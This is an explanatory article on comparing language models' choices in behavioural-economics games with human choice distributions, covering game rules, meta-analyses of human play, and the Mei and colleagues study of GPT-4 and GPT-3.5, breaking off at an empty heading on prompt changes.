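# Comparing language models' choices in economic games with the distribution of human choices

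## The games, and what it means to place a choice among human choices

Behavioural economists study generosity, trust and appetite for risk with short games about money. Each person reads a few lines of rules and makes a choice, and the choices of many people show how behaviour varies. In recent years researchers have given the same games to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared their choices with human ones. In the simplest game, a player divides $100 with a stranger who has no say in the split. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave this game to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. GPT-4 gave the stranger $50 in every valid answer from 30 separate sessions, while people gave about $26 on average.

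The question here is whether comparing GPT-4's choices with human choices can show how hard it was optimizing, and for what. Optimizing means steering towards options that rank high on some goal, and optimizing hard means reaching an option that few alternatives match. If only one person in a thousand does as well by some goal as the model does, the model seems to pursue that goal strongly, but if half of all people do, there is little to explain. The $50 gift already shows a problem with this comparison, because it ranks high among human gifts by generosity but low by the money the giver keeps.

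### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

GPT-4 is a chat-tuned model. OpenAI trained it first to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, and then to answer as a helpful assistant. In the second stage, human raters ranked candidate answers, and training made answers like the high-ranked ones more likely. Neither stage sets an objective for dividing money with strangers, and Mei and colleagues knew of no evidence that OpenAI had tuned the model for games like theirs. Researchers therefore have to infer any goal from the model's choices.

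A model can also give different answers to the same question. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software samples one, meaning that it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged; lower values favour the likelier tokens more, and near 0 the software takes the likeliest token every time. Mei and colleagues left the temperature at 1, so the unbroken run of $50 gifts came from the model's own probabilities and not from a setting that suppressed variation. GPT-4 might still give another amount occasionally, because an answer with a one-in-twenty chance of appearing on each draw would be missing from thirty draws about one time in five.

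Mei and colleagues asked GPT-4 how it would play for hypothetical dollars, because a chatbot cannot be paid. When economists refer to a player's "own payoff", they usually mean money the player can spend, but for the model it is a number in the prompt.

### The rules, and the selfish choice in each game

Mei and colleagues used six standard games from experimental economics. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) continues the comparison with newer models against the same human data. Each game with a partner has an own payoff (what the player earns), a partner payoff (what the other player earns) and a combined payoff (the sum of the two). With more than two players, the combined payoff is the total for the whole group.

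The division of $100 described above is the dictator game. The dictator decides how much to give, the other player receives it, and the game ends. The dictator earns the most by giving $0. The two payoffs always add up to $100, so the game measures only how a player shares a fixed sum.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. EconPort's *Ultimatum Game*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, uses $10 as its example. A responder who cares only about money accepts $1 because it is better than nothing. A proposer who foresees this offers $1, or even $0 if the responder would accept with nothing to gain. Mei and colleagues used $100 and asked the responder to name the lowest acceptable offer. The money-maximizing answer is $1.

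The proposer's choice is less simple than the textbook solution suggests, because real responders may reject a low offer. Suppose a proposer with $100 believes that an offer of $10 has a 30% chance of being accepted and that an offer of $50 is certain to be accepted. The low offer earns $27 on average (30% of $90) and the even split earns $50, so even a completely selfish proposer with those beliefs would offer half.

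Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, studied the investment game, which economists now usually call the trust game. An investor starts with, say, $100 and sends any part of it to a second player, the banker. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the banker returns as much of it as he likes. If the investor sends $50, the banker receives $150. The investor then finishes with $125 if the banker returns $75, or with only the $50 not sent if the banker returns nothing. The banker earns the most by returning nothing, and an investor who expects that should send nothing. But an investor who expects half of the tripled money back gains 50 cents on every dollar sent, and should send all $100. The investor's best choice changes from sending nothing to sending everything when the expected return passes one third of the tripled sum.

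In the public goods game, four players start with $20 each. Each decides how much to put into a common project, and every player then receives half of the total contributions. A contributed dollar therefore returns 50 cents to the contributor and $2 to the group as a whole. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with $40, and if nobody contributes, each keeps $20. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with $50 and the others with $30 each. Contributing $0 maximizes a player's own payoff whatever the others do, while contributing $20 maximizes the group's combined payoff.

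In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Mutual cooperation pays each player $400, and mutual defection pays each $300. If one player defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets $700 and the cooperator gets nothing. In a single round, defecting always earns more than cooperating, with $700 instead of $400 if the partner cooperates and $300 instead of nothing if the partner defects.

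Mei and colleagues had their players play five rounds, though. If both players care only about money and know this about each other, they defect in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the fourth, and so on back to the first. But a partner might instead play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Against that partner, constant defection earns $1,900 over five rounds, while cooperating four times and then defecting earns $2,300. A purely selfish player can therefore cooperate in the first round if they expect the partner to play this way.

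The bomb risk game has no partner at all. A player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open, one of which holds a bomb at a random position. Each box is worth a fixed amount, but the player loses everything if the bomb is among the opened boxes. With k boxes open the chance of avoiding the bomb is (100 − k)/100, so at $1 a box the player earns, on average,

k(100 − k)/100

dollars. That comes to $16 for 20 boxes, $24 for 40, $25 for 50 and $24 again for 60. The peak is at k = 50.

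Opening fifty boxes is the best choice only for someone who is indifferent to risk and cares only about average earnings. Crosetto and Filippin (2013), in *The “bomb” risk elicitation task*, designed the game to measure how far people depart from that indifference. They assume that a person values x dollars at x^r, where r = 1 means indifference to risk and a smaller r means more caution. The best number of boxes is then 100r/(1 + r), or about 33 when r = 0.5. A person who opens 33 boxes could be trying to get the highest average and doing it poorly, or could be maximizing perfectly with a cautious view of money, and we can't tell which from that choice alone. Crosetto and Filippin assume that people maximize and infer their caution from the choice. That is a reasonable way to measure attitudes to risk, but it can't be used to test whether a player maximizes, because it assumes that they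 do.

### A percentile needs a score

A reference distribution is the set of choices, with their frequencies, that we compare the model's choice with. Here it consists of choices that people made in the same game. To put the choices in order, we use a score, which is a rule that gives each choice a number. The model's percentile is the share of the reference distribution that scores at or below the model's choice.

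Ten imaginary people play the dictator game and give $0, $0, $0, $10, $20, $30, $40, $50, $50 and $60. Apart from their average of $26, these figures are only illustrative. If a model gives $50, where does it stand among the ten people?

| Score that orders the gifts | People who score the same or lower | Percentile of the $50 gift | People who score the same or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner payoff (generosity) | 9 of 10 | 90th | 3 of 10 |
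| Own payoff | 3 of 10 | 30th | 9 of 10 |
| Closeness to an even split | 10 of 10 | 100th | 2 of 10 |
| Combined payoff | 10 of 10 | 100th | 10 of 10 |

The same gift from the same model lands anywhere from the 30th to the 100th percentile. In the bottom row, every gift gives the same combined payoff, so everyone is at the 100th percentile and the percentile is uninformative. The last column helps identify such ties by counting how many people do at least as well.

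The count in the last column can also be used to measure optimization power in bits, an idea that goes back to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The measure in his post *Measuring Optimization Power* requires an ordering of outcomes by preference and a measure of how large the space of outcomes is. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, which describes what to expect if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. Human choices can serve as that default, but they fit the role awkwardly because people in these games have goals and pursue them with some skill. A model at the human median might therefore be optimizing about as hard as a typical person, or it might be pursuing something else and land there by accident.

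To test whether a model is optimizing, a researcher needs a score that isn't derived from the choice being judged. The researcher can fix the score before seeing the choice, or fit it to choices in one set of games and check whether it predicts choices in others. Inferring the score from the choice itself is circular. GPT-4 gives $50, which might suggest that it values even splits, and it does as well as possible on closeness to an even split. But a model that always gave $37 would also score perfectly on closeness to $37. Because some score puts any given choice at the top, a high rank on a score devised after seeing the choice is not evidence of optimization.

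### Different routes to $50

Even when the score is fixed in advance, different kinds of process could have produced the choice. A maximizer picks the option with the highest score it can find. A satisficer accepts any option whose score passes a threshold, and has no reason to look further once it has found one. A rule follower applies a fixed instruction to the situation without comparing scores. The difference matters most when the options get better. If a new division gives both players $80, a maximizer of combined payoff takes it, while a satisficer whose threshold is already met by $50 each may never consider it.

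In the dictator game, a maximizer, a satisficer and a rule follower can all give $50. A maximizer of its own payoff gives $0, but one that maximizes the product of the two payoffs gives $50, because the product rewards both a large total and an even division. A gift of $26 scores 74 × 26 = 1,924, while a gift of $50 gets the highest possible score, 2,500. A satisficer might require that each player end up with at least $40. Every gift from $40 to $60 meets that requirement, and if the satisficer considers the even split first, it gives $50 every time. A rule follower gives $50 if its rule is "when you share with a stranger, go halves." Thirty identical answers fit all three equally well, so the consistency of GPT-4's gifts does not show that it was maximizing anything.

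A rule of taking half would carry over to other games. In the bomb risk game, it would mean choosing 50 of the 100 boxes, which is also the number that maximizes average earnings. A player who always goes for the middle would therefore make the same choice as one who worked out the expected value.

Changing the game can separate some of the candidates. Suppose the experimenter triples every dollar that the dictator gives away. A maximizer of combined payoff, which could have given $50 in the original game because all gifts tied, now gives the full $100. An agent that wants equal payoffs gives $25, since each player then has $75. An agent that follows the rule of giving half still gives $50. So does one that maximizes the product of the payoffs, because tripling the gift multiplies every product by three and doesn't change which gift scores highest. The satisficer with its $40 threshold can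 also stay at $50. If a model moved to $25 or $100, a researcher would learn a good deal about its goal. If it stayed at $50, it could still be a product maximizer, a satisficer or a rule follower.

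## What people choose, and how far it depends on the experiment

Just over half of the people who play the dictator game give either nothing or exactly half of the money. Christoph Engel's meta-analysis *Dictator games* (2011) combined the results of 131 papers and found that dictators gave 28.35% of the money on average. Where individual choices were available, 36.11% of people gave nothing, 16.74% gave exactly half, 5.44% gave everything, and about 42% gave some other amount.

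The average lies between the two largest groups and describes hardly anyone in either. *Are women more generous than men?* (Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson, 2021), a newer meta-analysis, found the same pattern in the raw data of 53 papers, most of them too recent for Engel to include. The 11,829 people who divided money with an anonymous individual gave 28.2% on average, with peaks at zero and half. The standard deviation, a measure of how far choices typically lie from the mean, was 24.9 percentage points. A bell curve with that mean and spread would put about 13% of people below zero, which the rules don't allow, and would have no peak at zero or half.

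The peaks affect percentiles because many people tie at them. A model that gives nothing as dictator earns the highest possible payoff for itself, but so do the 36% of Engel's dictators who give nothing, so maximizing money is ordinary behaviour in this game. A model that gives half is more generous than most people, but at least 22% of Engel's dictators (those who gave half plus those who gave everything) were as generous or more so.

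### Offers, rejections and trust

In the ultimatum game, where the responder can reject the split, offers are higher. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40.4% on average, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Most of the papers reported only averages, so the meta-analysis cannot show how offers varied among the people in each experiment. The average offer was 26% in one experiment in Peru and 51% in one in Japan, but individual offers could vary much more than these averages.

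*Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of ultimatum and dictator games, reports that most ultimatum proposers share equally, though the average offer is 40%. If half of proposers offered 50%, the other half would have to offer 30% on average. The meta-analysis also reports that most responders reject offers of 20% or less. An even offer is therefore weak evidence of generosity, because a selfish proposer may make it to avoid rejection. Average ultimatum offers are 12 percentage points higher than average dictator gifts, which gives a rough idea of how much this caution adds, though different people played in the two sets of experiments.

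The standard summary of the trust game is *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), which combines 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants in total. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) takes two human benchmarks from meta-analyses of this game: investors send 50% of their money, and bankers return 37% of the amount available to them.

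These two averages put a selfish investor's return just above the break-even point of one third. If bankers return 37% of the tripled money however much they receive, each dollar sent brings back $1.11, and an investor who sends all $100 ends with $111. At a return of 30%, the same investor ends with $90, so a small difference between two groups of bankers can reverse the ranking of the investor's choices by own payoff. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (2006) notes that investors lost money on average in the original experiment by Berg and colleagues and in many later ones. In the original, investors with $10 sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.66.

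Individual results in that experiment varied widely around the averages. Of the 32 investors, two sent nothing and five sent everything. Some bankers returned nothing or a single dollar, while others returned more than the investor had sent. An investor paired with a banker who returned the average amount would have roughly broken even, but few investors had such a partner.

### Adding the option to take

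People's choices, and so all these figures, can depend heavily on the details of the experiment. In *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier analysis of 84 trust games, Johnson and Mislin attributed about 40% of the variance in trust and 30% in trustworthiness to differences in experimental protocol.

The best-known example in the dictator game is the option to take money from the other player, which most experiments leave out. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave every player $5 and each dictator another $5 that they could share. In this ordinary version, 71% of dictators gave something. That fell to 35% in a second group, which could also take $1 from the other player, and to 10% in a third, which could take all $5.

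About half of the people who would have given something no longer did so once they could take $1. This is hard to explain if people care only about how much each player ends up with. A dictator who prefers giving $1 to giving nothing can still give $1 when taking is allowed, and should still prefer it, so the new option should affect only those who would rather take.

Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, also found that people could switch from giving money to taking it when the rules allowed taking. He considered two explanations. People may judge an option by comparing it with the others, so that giving nothing seems mean when it is the worst thing they can do and decent when they could have taken money. Or they may read the available options as a hint about what the experimenter wants, so that if they can only give money away, the experiment seems to be about giving. Bardsley thought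 his data favoured the second explanation. Under either explanation, a utility function that contains only the two payoffs and was fitted to an ordinary dictator game would predict the wrong choices in a game that allows taking.

Engel's meta-analysis found no statistically significant effect of the option to take. In *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, Zhang and Ortmann (2014) repeated his analysis and confirmed most of it, but traced this result to how he coded the option. In their version, the option to take lowers giving by an economically and statistically significant amount, which agrees with List and Bardsley.

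A similar-sounding change to the game has the opposite effect. In a taking game, the money starts with the recipient, and the dictator decides how much to take. The possible final divisions can be the same as in the ordinary game, with only the starting point and the wording changed. Flage (2025), in *Taking games*, compared the two versions across 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions. Dictators left recipients about 35.5% of the money in the taking game and 27.5% in the ordinary game. This 8-point difference is small compared with the spread among individuals, but an agent concerned only with the final payoffs would ignore the change that causes it. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found another effect of this kind, in which dictators leave recipients significantly better off when dividing a loss than when dividing a gain.

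### Whose money it is, and who is watching

In most experiments, the experimenter gives the dictator the money. In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002) had some dictators earn it instead by answering questions from a business-school admission test. Fewer than 20% of dictators gave nothing when the money was unearned, compared with 70% or more when they had earned it. When dictators had earned the money and the experimenter also could not tell who had given what, about 95% gave nothing. The pattern was much the same whether the amount was $10 or $40.

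The last of these versions used a double-blind procedure, in which neither the recipient nor the experimenter can tell who made which choice. Hoffman, McCabe, Shachat and Smith (1994), in *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, had introduced it to dictator games with unearned money, and about two thirds of their dictators gave nothing. Such procedures cut giving roughly in half. Only about a quarter of the participants in the data of Bilén and colleagues chose under double-blind conditions, so the familiar average of 28% mostly describes people who knew that a researcher could see their choices.

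Participants in a dictator game know they are in an experiment, even when the design is double-blind. Winking and Mizer (2013), in *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving*, ran the game with people who did not know. At bus stops in Las Vegas, an actor who claimed to be in a hurry gave casino chips to a stranger and mentioned that the stranger could share them with another person waiting nearby. Nobody who was unaware of the experiment shared any. A commentary, *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, suggests that laboratory gifts may reflect what people think they should do in a study on altruism.

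One field experiment can't settle that, and the participants' awareness wasn't the only difference from a laboratory. A stranger at a bus stop may not know what the other person expects, or may find it awkward to start a conversation about money. But the suggestion still matters for comparisons with chatbots. A prompt that explains the dictator game and asks for a number is more like a laboratory than a bus stop, and the model's training text may well have included descriptions of the game. If people's gifts partly reflect their idea of how a good participant behaves, a model's gift might reflect the same idea. The gifts could then match without being much evidence of what either the people or the model would do with money elsewhere.

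### Real money and large sums

Chatbots play for imaginary money, while the human figures come almost entirely from games with real money. Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded hypothetical experiments, and Bilén and colleagues required a monetary endowment. People may be more generous when giving costs them nothing, and hypothetical payment also affects the spread of choices. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) compared real and hypothetical payments in an online experiment with 1,195 people. Hypothetical choices varied less and clustered around the equal split, although the researchers had expected real money to make choices more uniform. The same happened in a second experiment with 308 people and £5 at stake.

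All thirty of GPT-4's gifts were $50. They are closer to an even split than the choices of people playing for real money, and they vary less. Hypothetical human choices differ from paid ones in the same two ways, so part of the difference may come from the missing money. The size of that part is unknown, because hypothetical human choices still vary and GPT-4's did not. A fair comparison needs a group of people who answer the same hypothetical question.

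When the money is real, the size of the sum matters less than one might expect. The ultimatum experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues combined divided sums worth between 0.0034% and 17.6% of a country's annual income per person. Moving from the smallest sum to the largest lowered the average offer by less than 6 percentage points. Responders rejected fewer offers when the sum was larger, but they were much more sensitive to their share of it. Increasing the sum by 48% reduced rejections only as much as increasing the responder's share by one percentage point. If responders cared only about cash, a 48% larger sum would have had a far bigger effect than raising their share from, say, 40% to 41% of the original sum.

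The way the experimenter collects the answer mattered more. In most ultimatum experiments, the responder sees an offer and accepts or rejects it. In others, the responder names the lowest acceptable offer in advance, as Mei and colleagues asked GPT-4 to do. Rejection rates were about 13 percentage points higher in experiments that asked for a minimum, and proposers offered more. A researcher who compares a model's stated minimum with people's responses to actual offers would therefore be comparing answers to two different questions.

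### Recipients and populations

In the data of Bilén and colleagues, people gave an average of 48.0% to charities (standard deviation 37.6 points), 20 points more than they gave to an anonymous person, and many gave everything. But about 1,400 of the roughly 3,200 charity decisions came from a single study in which people could only give all or nothing. That rule pushes choices to the two extremes, so some of the wider spread in gifts to charities comes from the rule rather than the recipient.

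The dictator's sex, the subject of the analysis, made much less difference. Women gave 2.3 percentage points more than men to an anonymous person and 10.9 points more to a charity. Replacing an evenly mixed sample with an all-female one would raise the average gift to an anonymous person by just over one point.

Differences between societies can be larger. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd, Bowles and colleagues, 2001) reports results from the ultimatum game and related experiments in 15 small-scale societies, including groups of foragers, herders and small farmers. Average ultimatum offers ranged from 26% of the stake among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the Lamalera, a whaling community in Indonesia. The Machiguenga accepted nearly every offer, including very low ones, while the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes rejected offers of more than half.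 Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where making a living depended more on cooperation outside the family.

Oosterbeek and colleagues found no significant differences in offers between broad regions of the world. The conflict with Henrich and colleagues is less direct than it seems, because a region such as "South America" can contain both university students in a capital and the Machiguenga, and 28 of the 75 results came from the United States. Responders did differ by region. Those in Asia rejected more offers than Americans, and Americans in the east rejected more than those in the west. Of the cultural traits the meta-analysis tested, only respect for authority was related to offers. People offered less where respect for authority was higher. Measures of individualism, trust and attitudes to competition had no clear relation to what people offered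 or rejected.

Comparisons between individual countries are unreliable. Roth and colleagues found higher offers in the United States than in Japan in 1991, but Buchan and colleagues found the reverse in 1999. Each study usually tested one city per country, so a difference between Pittsburgh and Tokyo could be due to the cities or the groups of students rather than the countries. Some averages also come from very few people. The 26% average in Peru comes from 21 participants, and the 51% average in Japan comes from 11.

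A large sample doesn't remove this problem if it comes from a narrow set of places. In Bilén and colleagues' sample, about 84% of the participants with a recorded region lived in Europe or North America, and nearly half of all participants were students. Only 153 people out of about 15,000 were from South America. Mei and colleagues compared GPT-4 with players who came largely from classrooms.

### One person's choices

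Almost all of these figures come from many people who each chose once, or whose choices researchers averaged. They measure differences among people (between-person variation) but don't directly measure differences among one person's repeated choices (within-person variation). Engel's figures could come from a population in which 36% of people always give nothing, or from one in which everyone gives nothing 36% of the time, because a histogram of single choices looks the same for both.

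The distinction matters because thirty answers from one model resemble thirty choices by one person more than single choices by thirty people. A simple model separates the two kinds of variation. Suppose each person has a stable average gift, and each choice departs from it at random. Then

total variance = between-person variance + within-person variance,

and the correlation between people's choices on two occasions equals the between-person share of the total. With the standard deviation of 24.9 points in the dictator data and an assumed correlation of 0.5, half of the variance would lie within people, and a single person's gifts would have a standard deviation of about 17.6 points. With a correlation of 0.8 it would be about 11. These correlations are only illustrations, but they show how much depends on the answer.

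Bilén and colleagues averaged the choices of anyone who played several rounds, so that each person would count once. This is sensible for comparing men with women, but it removes the variation within each person's choices and can blur the peaks in the distribution. For example, someone who gives nothing in one round and half in the next is recorded as giving a quarter.

Researchers who study individuals therefore have each person make many choices, often while changing the price of giving. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, gave 176 students tokens to divide with another player. A token might be worth three times as much to the recipient as to the giver in one decision and a third as much in another. Each student made at least eight decisions. The researchers then looked for contradictions, in which a student picked division A when B was available, and later picked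 B when A was available and would have left tokens over. No fixed ranking of the divisions can explain both choices. About nine in ten students never contradicted themselves, and most of the contradictions among the rest were small.

The students were consistent, but they differed from one another. About 23% kept everything at every price. Another 14% always made the two payoffs equal, giving more tokens when each token was worth less to the recipient. About 6% gave away every token worth more to the recipient and kept every token worth more to themselves, which maximizes the combined payoff. The other 57% fitted none of these patterns exactly. An ordinary dictator game could not have separated the students who equalized payoffs from those who maximized the combined payoff, since both groups could give half.

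In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, unlike in the usual procedure, every student both gave and received. Some students may have kept or given more because they expected to receive something from another player. The study's percentages are therefore a better guide to the variety of human motives than to how common each motive is in the standard game.

Someone choosing at random has some chance of avoiding contradictions over eight decisions. *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2007) used fifty decisions, with the price of giving varying at random, and contradictions are very hard to avoid by luck over that many. Most people still came close to full consistency, though their willingness to give and their response to the price of giving varied widely from person to person. Such consistency is compatible with maximizing a stable utility function, but it does not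 require any calculation. Someone who always keeps everything will pass every such test, and so will someone who always gives away half of the tokens.

Both experiments took place within a single session. In *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable*, Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) studied the decisions of more than 1,400 people across games and over time. Those who gave more in one cooperation game tended to give more in the others. Decisions that people made an average of 124 days apart were about as strongly related. However, willingness to punish others for breaking a norm was not related to cooperation. A person's gift as a dictator therefore helps predict how they would play the public goods game, but it may not help much in predicting whether they would pay to punish someone who contributed nothing.

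*Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* reports an experiment in which the same people in Russia, South Africa and the United States played both the dictator game and the trust game. Earlier researchers had given the two games to separate groups and compared the averages. The amount investors sent depended mostly on how much they expected to get back, and partly on unconditional kindness, which the researchers measured with dictator gifts. The amount bankers returned depended mainly on unconditional kindness, and less on a wish to repay trust.

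People have stable tendencies, but these do not determine every choice. Someone who gives half today will probably be more generous than average in four months, but may not give half again. A model that gives the same amount every time varies less than a human population. It may also vary less than most individuals do, but establishing that requires repeated choices by the same people.

### Choosing a human distribution

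How unusual it is for a model to give away half of its money depends on which experiment it is compared with. In Engel's data, at least 22% of people give half or more. In List's version with the option to take $5, at most 10% do, because only 10% give anything. In Las Vegas, nobody gave half or more. A researcher who calls the human data "the human distribution" has to say first which people were playing and under what rules.

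The population is the easiest part to overlook, because a large sample looks representative. Nothing about language models makes American students, online workers or Amazonian farmers the natural standard for comparison. A broad sample might suit a study of a chatbot with users all over the world, while a study comparing it with the people who wrote most of its training text would need a different sample. A researcher can also report the model's percentile in several populations and check whether the conclusion holds across them.

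Stakes and wording are easier to match. If the model plays for hypothetical dollars, at least one group of people should too, because payment changes both the average and the spread of choices. People should read the same instructions as the model, including where the money starts and how the recipient is described. If the model names its lowest acceptable offer, the human responders should name theirs.

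The set of options needs the same care, including the size of the steps. With $4 to divide in whole dollars, a player can give exactly half. With $5, the player has to give $2 or $3, so the distribution cannot peak at an even split. Meta-analyses mix many such designs, so their averages are useful for summarizing the literature but less suitable as a standard for a particular prompt. Bin Tareaf observes that the central human results are distributions and trajectories, not single numbers, yet his benchmark relies on published averages for the ultimatum, dictator and trust games. A model that always gave 28% of its money would match the dictator benchmark perfectly, even though very few of the people in the underlying studies behaved that way.

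## ChatGPT compared with 88,595 players

*A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2024) appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2024, and later researchers have reused its human data and method. It tested two models from March 2023, so its results describe those two models, not chatbots in general.

### The players

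The human choices come from MobLab, an online platform where instructors run economic games with their classes. The data cover 88,595 people from 59 countries, who played in 15,236 sessions between 2015 and 2023. More than half of the sessions took place in the United States, and most players were college or high school students.

Accounts of the study often give a larger number of people, such as the 108,314 in Scimex's *Is ChatGPT a better person than you?*, which carries the journal's media release. That total includes 19,719 people who answered a separate personality questionnaire. Each game had far fewer than 88,595 players. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) used a slightly different selection of the MobLab data, with at most one choice per person in each game. That selection has 10,335 dictators, 5,291 ultimatum proposers and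 1,570 bankers.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that many of the MobLab players had no money at stake. This makes the players a better match for a chatbot with hypothetical dollars than the paid participants behind most published averages, and the lack of payment can explain less of the difference between the chatbot and the players. In the dictator game, the MobLab players gave away about 26% of the sum on average, close to the 28% in the meta-analyses. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lin and colleagues, which found that behaviour in MobLab games broadly agrees with laboratory results.

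The four researchers behind the original study all worked on this later paper. It discloses that one of them, Walter Yuan, is MobLab's chief executive, and that two others, Matthew Jackson and Qiaozhu Mei, are unpaid advisers with ownership stakes in the company.

### The models and the prompt

Mei and colleagues tested gpt-4-0314 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. The number at the end of each name is the date of a snapshot, a fixed version of the model that OpenAI does not update. The researchers used OpenAI's programming interface, which let them specify the exact snapshot. They kept the default settings, including a temperature of 1 and a standing instruction that tells the model it is a helpful assistant. After that instruction, they gave the model the rules of the game and asked for one concrete choice in brackets.

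For most roles, the researchers opened 30 independent sessions, so the model had no memory of its earlier answers. They collected more answers in two games, aiming for 80 in the bomb risk game and 90 in the prisoner's dilemma. Software extracted the number from each answer, and the researchers checked it by hand.

In the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, 1.3% of GPT-4's sessions and 12.7% of GPT-3.5's contained an answer with no valid choice. The researchers left those sessions out without replacing them. GPT-4 lost too few sessions to matter, but the loss could shift an average for GPT-3.5 by a few dollars if the missing sessions would have gone differently from the rest.

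### The choices, game by game

The table gives the average choice in each role, with the standard deviation in brackets. The human figures come from Jackson and colleagues, except in the prisoner's dilemma, and the model figures come from Mei and colleagues. GPT-4's averages as investor and banker, and both models' averages in the public goods game, are calculated from the average payoffs in the study.

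| Role and choice | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator: gift out of $100 | $25.7 (21.7) | $35.2 (13.5) | $50 (0) |
| Ultimatum proposer: offer out of $100 | $44.1 (20.0) | $45.2 (12.1) | $50 (0) |
| Ultimatum responder: lowest acceptable offer | $34.9 (20.3) | $32.5 (14.7) | peaks at $1 and $50 |
| Trust game investor: amount sent out of $100 | $42.0 (36.1) | $36.3 (12.7) | $46.1 (about 7) |
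| Trust game banker: amount returned out of $150 | $59.4 (39.5) | $112.5 (27.5) | $89.2 (about 12) |
| Public goods: contribution out of $20 | $8.9 (5.8) | $11.2 (about 1.5) | $10.3 (about 0.5) |
| Bomb risk: boxes opened out of 100 | 45.4 (24.7) | 39.8 (16.3) | 57.6 (17.4) |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation in round one | 45.1% | 76.7% | 91.7% |

Both models vary less than people in every row where the table gives a standard deviation. But Mei and colleagues caution that each model's spread comes from asking the same model repeatedly, and may be about as wide as one person's would be.

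In the dictator game, GPT-3.5's gifts ranged from $20 to $80, and $30 was the most common. Both models always gave something, whereas many people give nothing.

People offered about $18 more as proposers in the ultimatum game than they gave in the dictator game, and GPT-3.5 offered $10 more. GPT-4 offered $50 in both games. The threat of rejection may not affect its offers, or it may not raise its offer because $50 is already unlikely to be rejected.

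The even split was also profitable. Mei and colleagues calculated what each player would earn on average against a randomly chosen MobLab player. GPT-4's offer of $50 would earn it $45.98, because about 92% of human responders would accept it. The average human proposer would earn $33.51, so offering $50 would make sense even for a player who cared only about money.

About 31% of random human pairs failed to agree, nearly twice the 16.2% rejection rate in the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues. Much of the difference is probably because MobLab responders name the minimum offer they will accept in advance, a method associated with higher rejection rates.

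When GPT-4 played the responder, the minimum offer it would accept was most often $1, the same as for a responder who cares only about money. A second group of its answers clustered at $50. The average would fall between the two, at an amount GPT-4 rarely named. People's answers are also divided, but less sharply. Fewer than a fifth would accept $1, and their most common minimum is close to $50.

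In the trust game, GPT-4 usually sent half of its $100 and never sent more. It sent $46 on average, a few dollars above the human average. The median person sent just $30, but a group of people who sent everything raised the human average. GPT-3.5 sent less than people did on average, although both models sent more according to a figure caption in the January 2024 preprint.

When GPT-4 played the banker and had $150 after a $50 investment, it mostly returned either $100, which is the original $50 plus half of the $100 profit, or $75, which is half of the whole sum. The average and its standard error match 17 sessions with a $100 return and 13 with a $75 return. Neither return leaves the players equally well off, though both sound fair. The investor had kept $50, so a return of $50 would have left each player with $100.

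GPT-4's most common rule for how much to return also changed with the size of the investment. When the investor sent all $100, GPT-4 more often returned half of the tripled sum. GPT-3.5 mostly used the first rule at every investment size, though it occasionally returned everything.

**Public goods.** Both models most often contributed $10, half of their $20 endowment, and their average contributions were one or two dollars above the human average. Over several rounds, GPT-4 mostly repeated its first contribution whatever the others did, while GPT-3.5 tended to contribute more after a round that left it with more than $20.

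**Bomb risk.** Both models most often opened 50 boxes, the number that maximizes average earnings, and Mei and colleagues describe GPT-4 as risk-neutral on this basis. That description fits GPT-4's most common answer, but in nearly 14% of its answers it opened 99 boxes, which leaves one chance in a hundred of avoiding the bomb and earns 0.99 points on average, compared with 25 points for 50 boxes. A distinct group of people open a single box, which also earns 0.99 points on average.

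The bomb's position is random in every round, so an explosion is no reason to change how many boxes to open. But GPT-3.5 opened only about 26 boxes after one explosion and 15 after two, and went back to about 49 after a safe round. People reacted in the same direction but less strongly. GPT-4 still preferred 50 after an explosion, though its answers varied more.

**Prisoner's dilemma.** Players chose between cards labeled "push" and "pull", neutral words that did not reveal which move was cooperative. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round 91.7% of the time, twice as often as people. (A separate count of the five-round game gives 29 of 30 sessions.) In that round, cooperating costs a player $300 whatever the partner does and gives the partner $400 more. Against human partners, GPT-4 earned an average of $205 in the first round, while the average person earned $345, though cooperating at the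 start can raise earnings in later rounds.

When the partner defected in the first round, every GPT-4 session that had cooperated defected in the second. The researchers compare this with tit-for-tat. But after the partner defected again, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in the third round in 25 of 30 sessions, whereas a tit-for-tat player would have kept defecting.

### Changing the prompt

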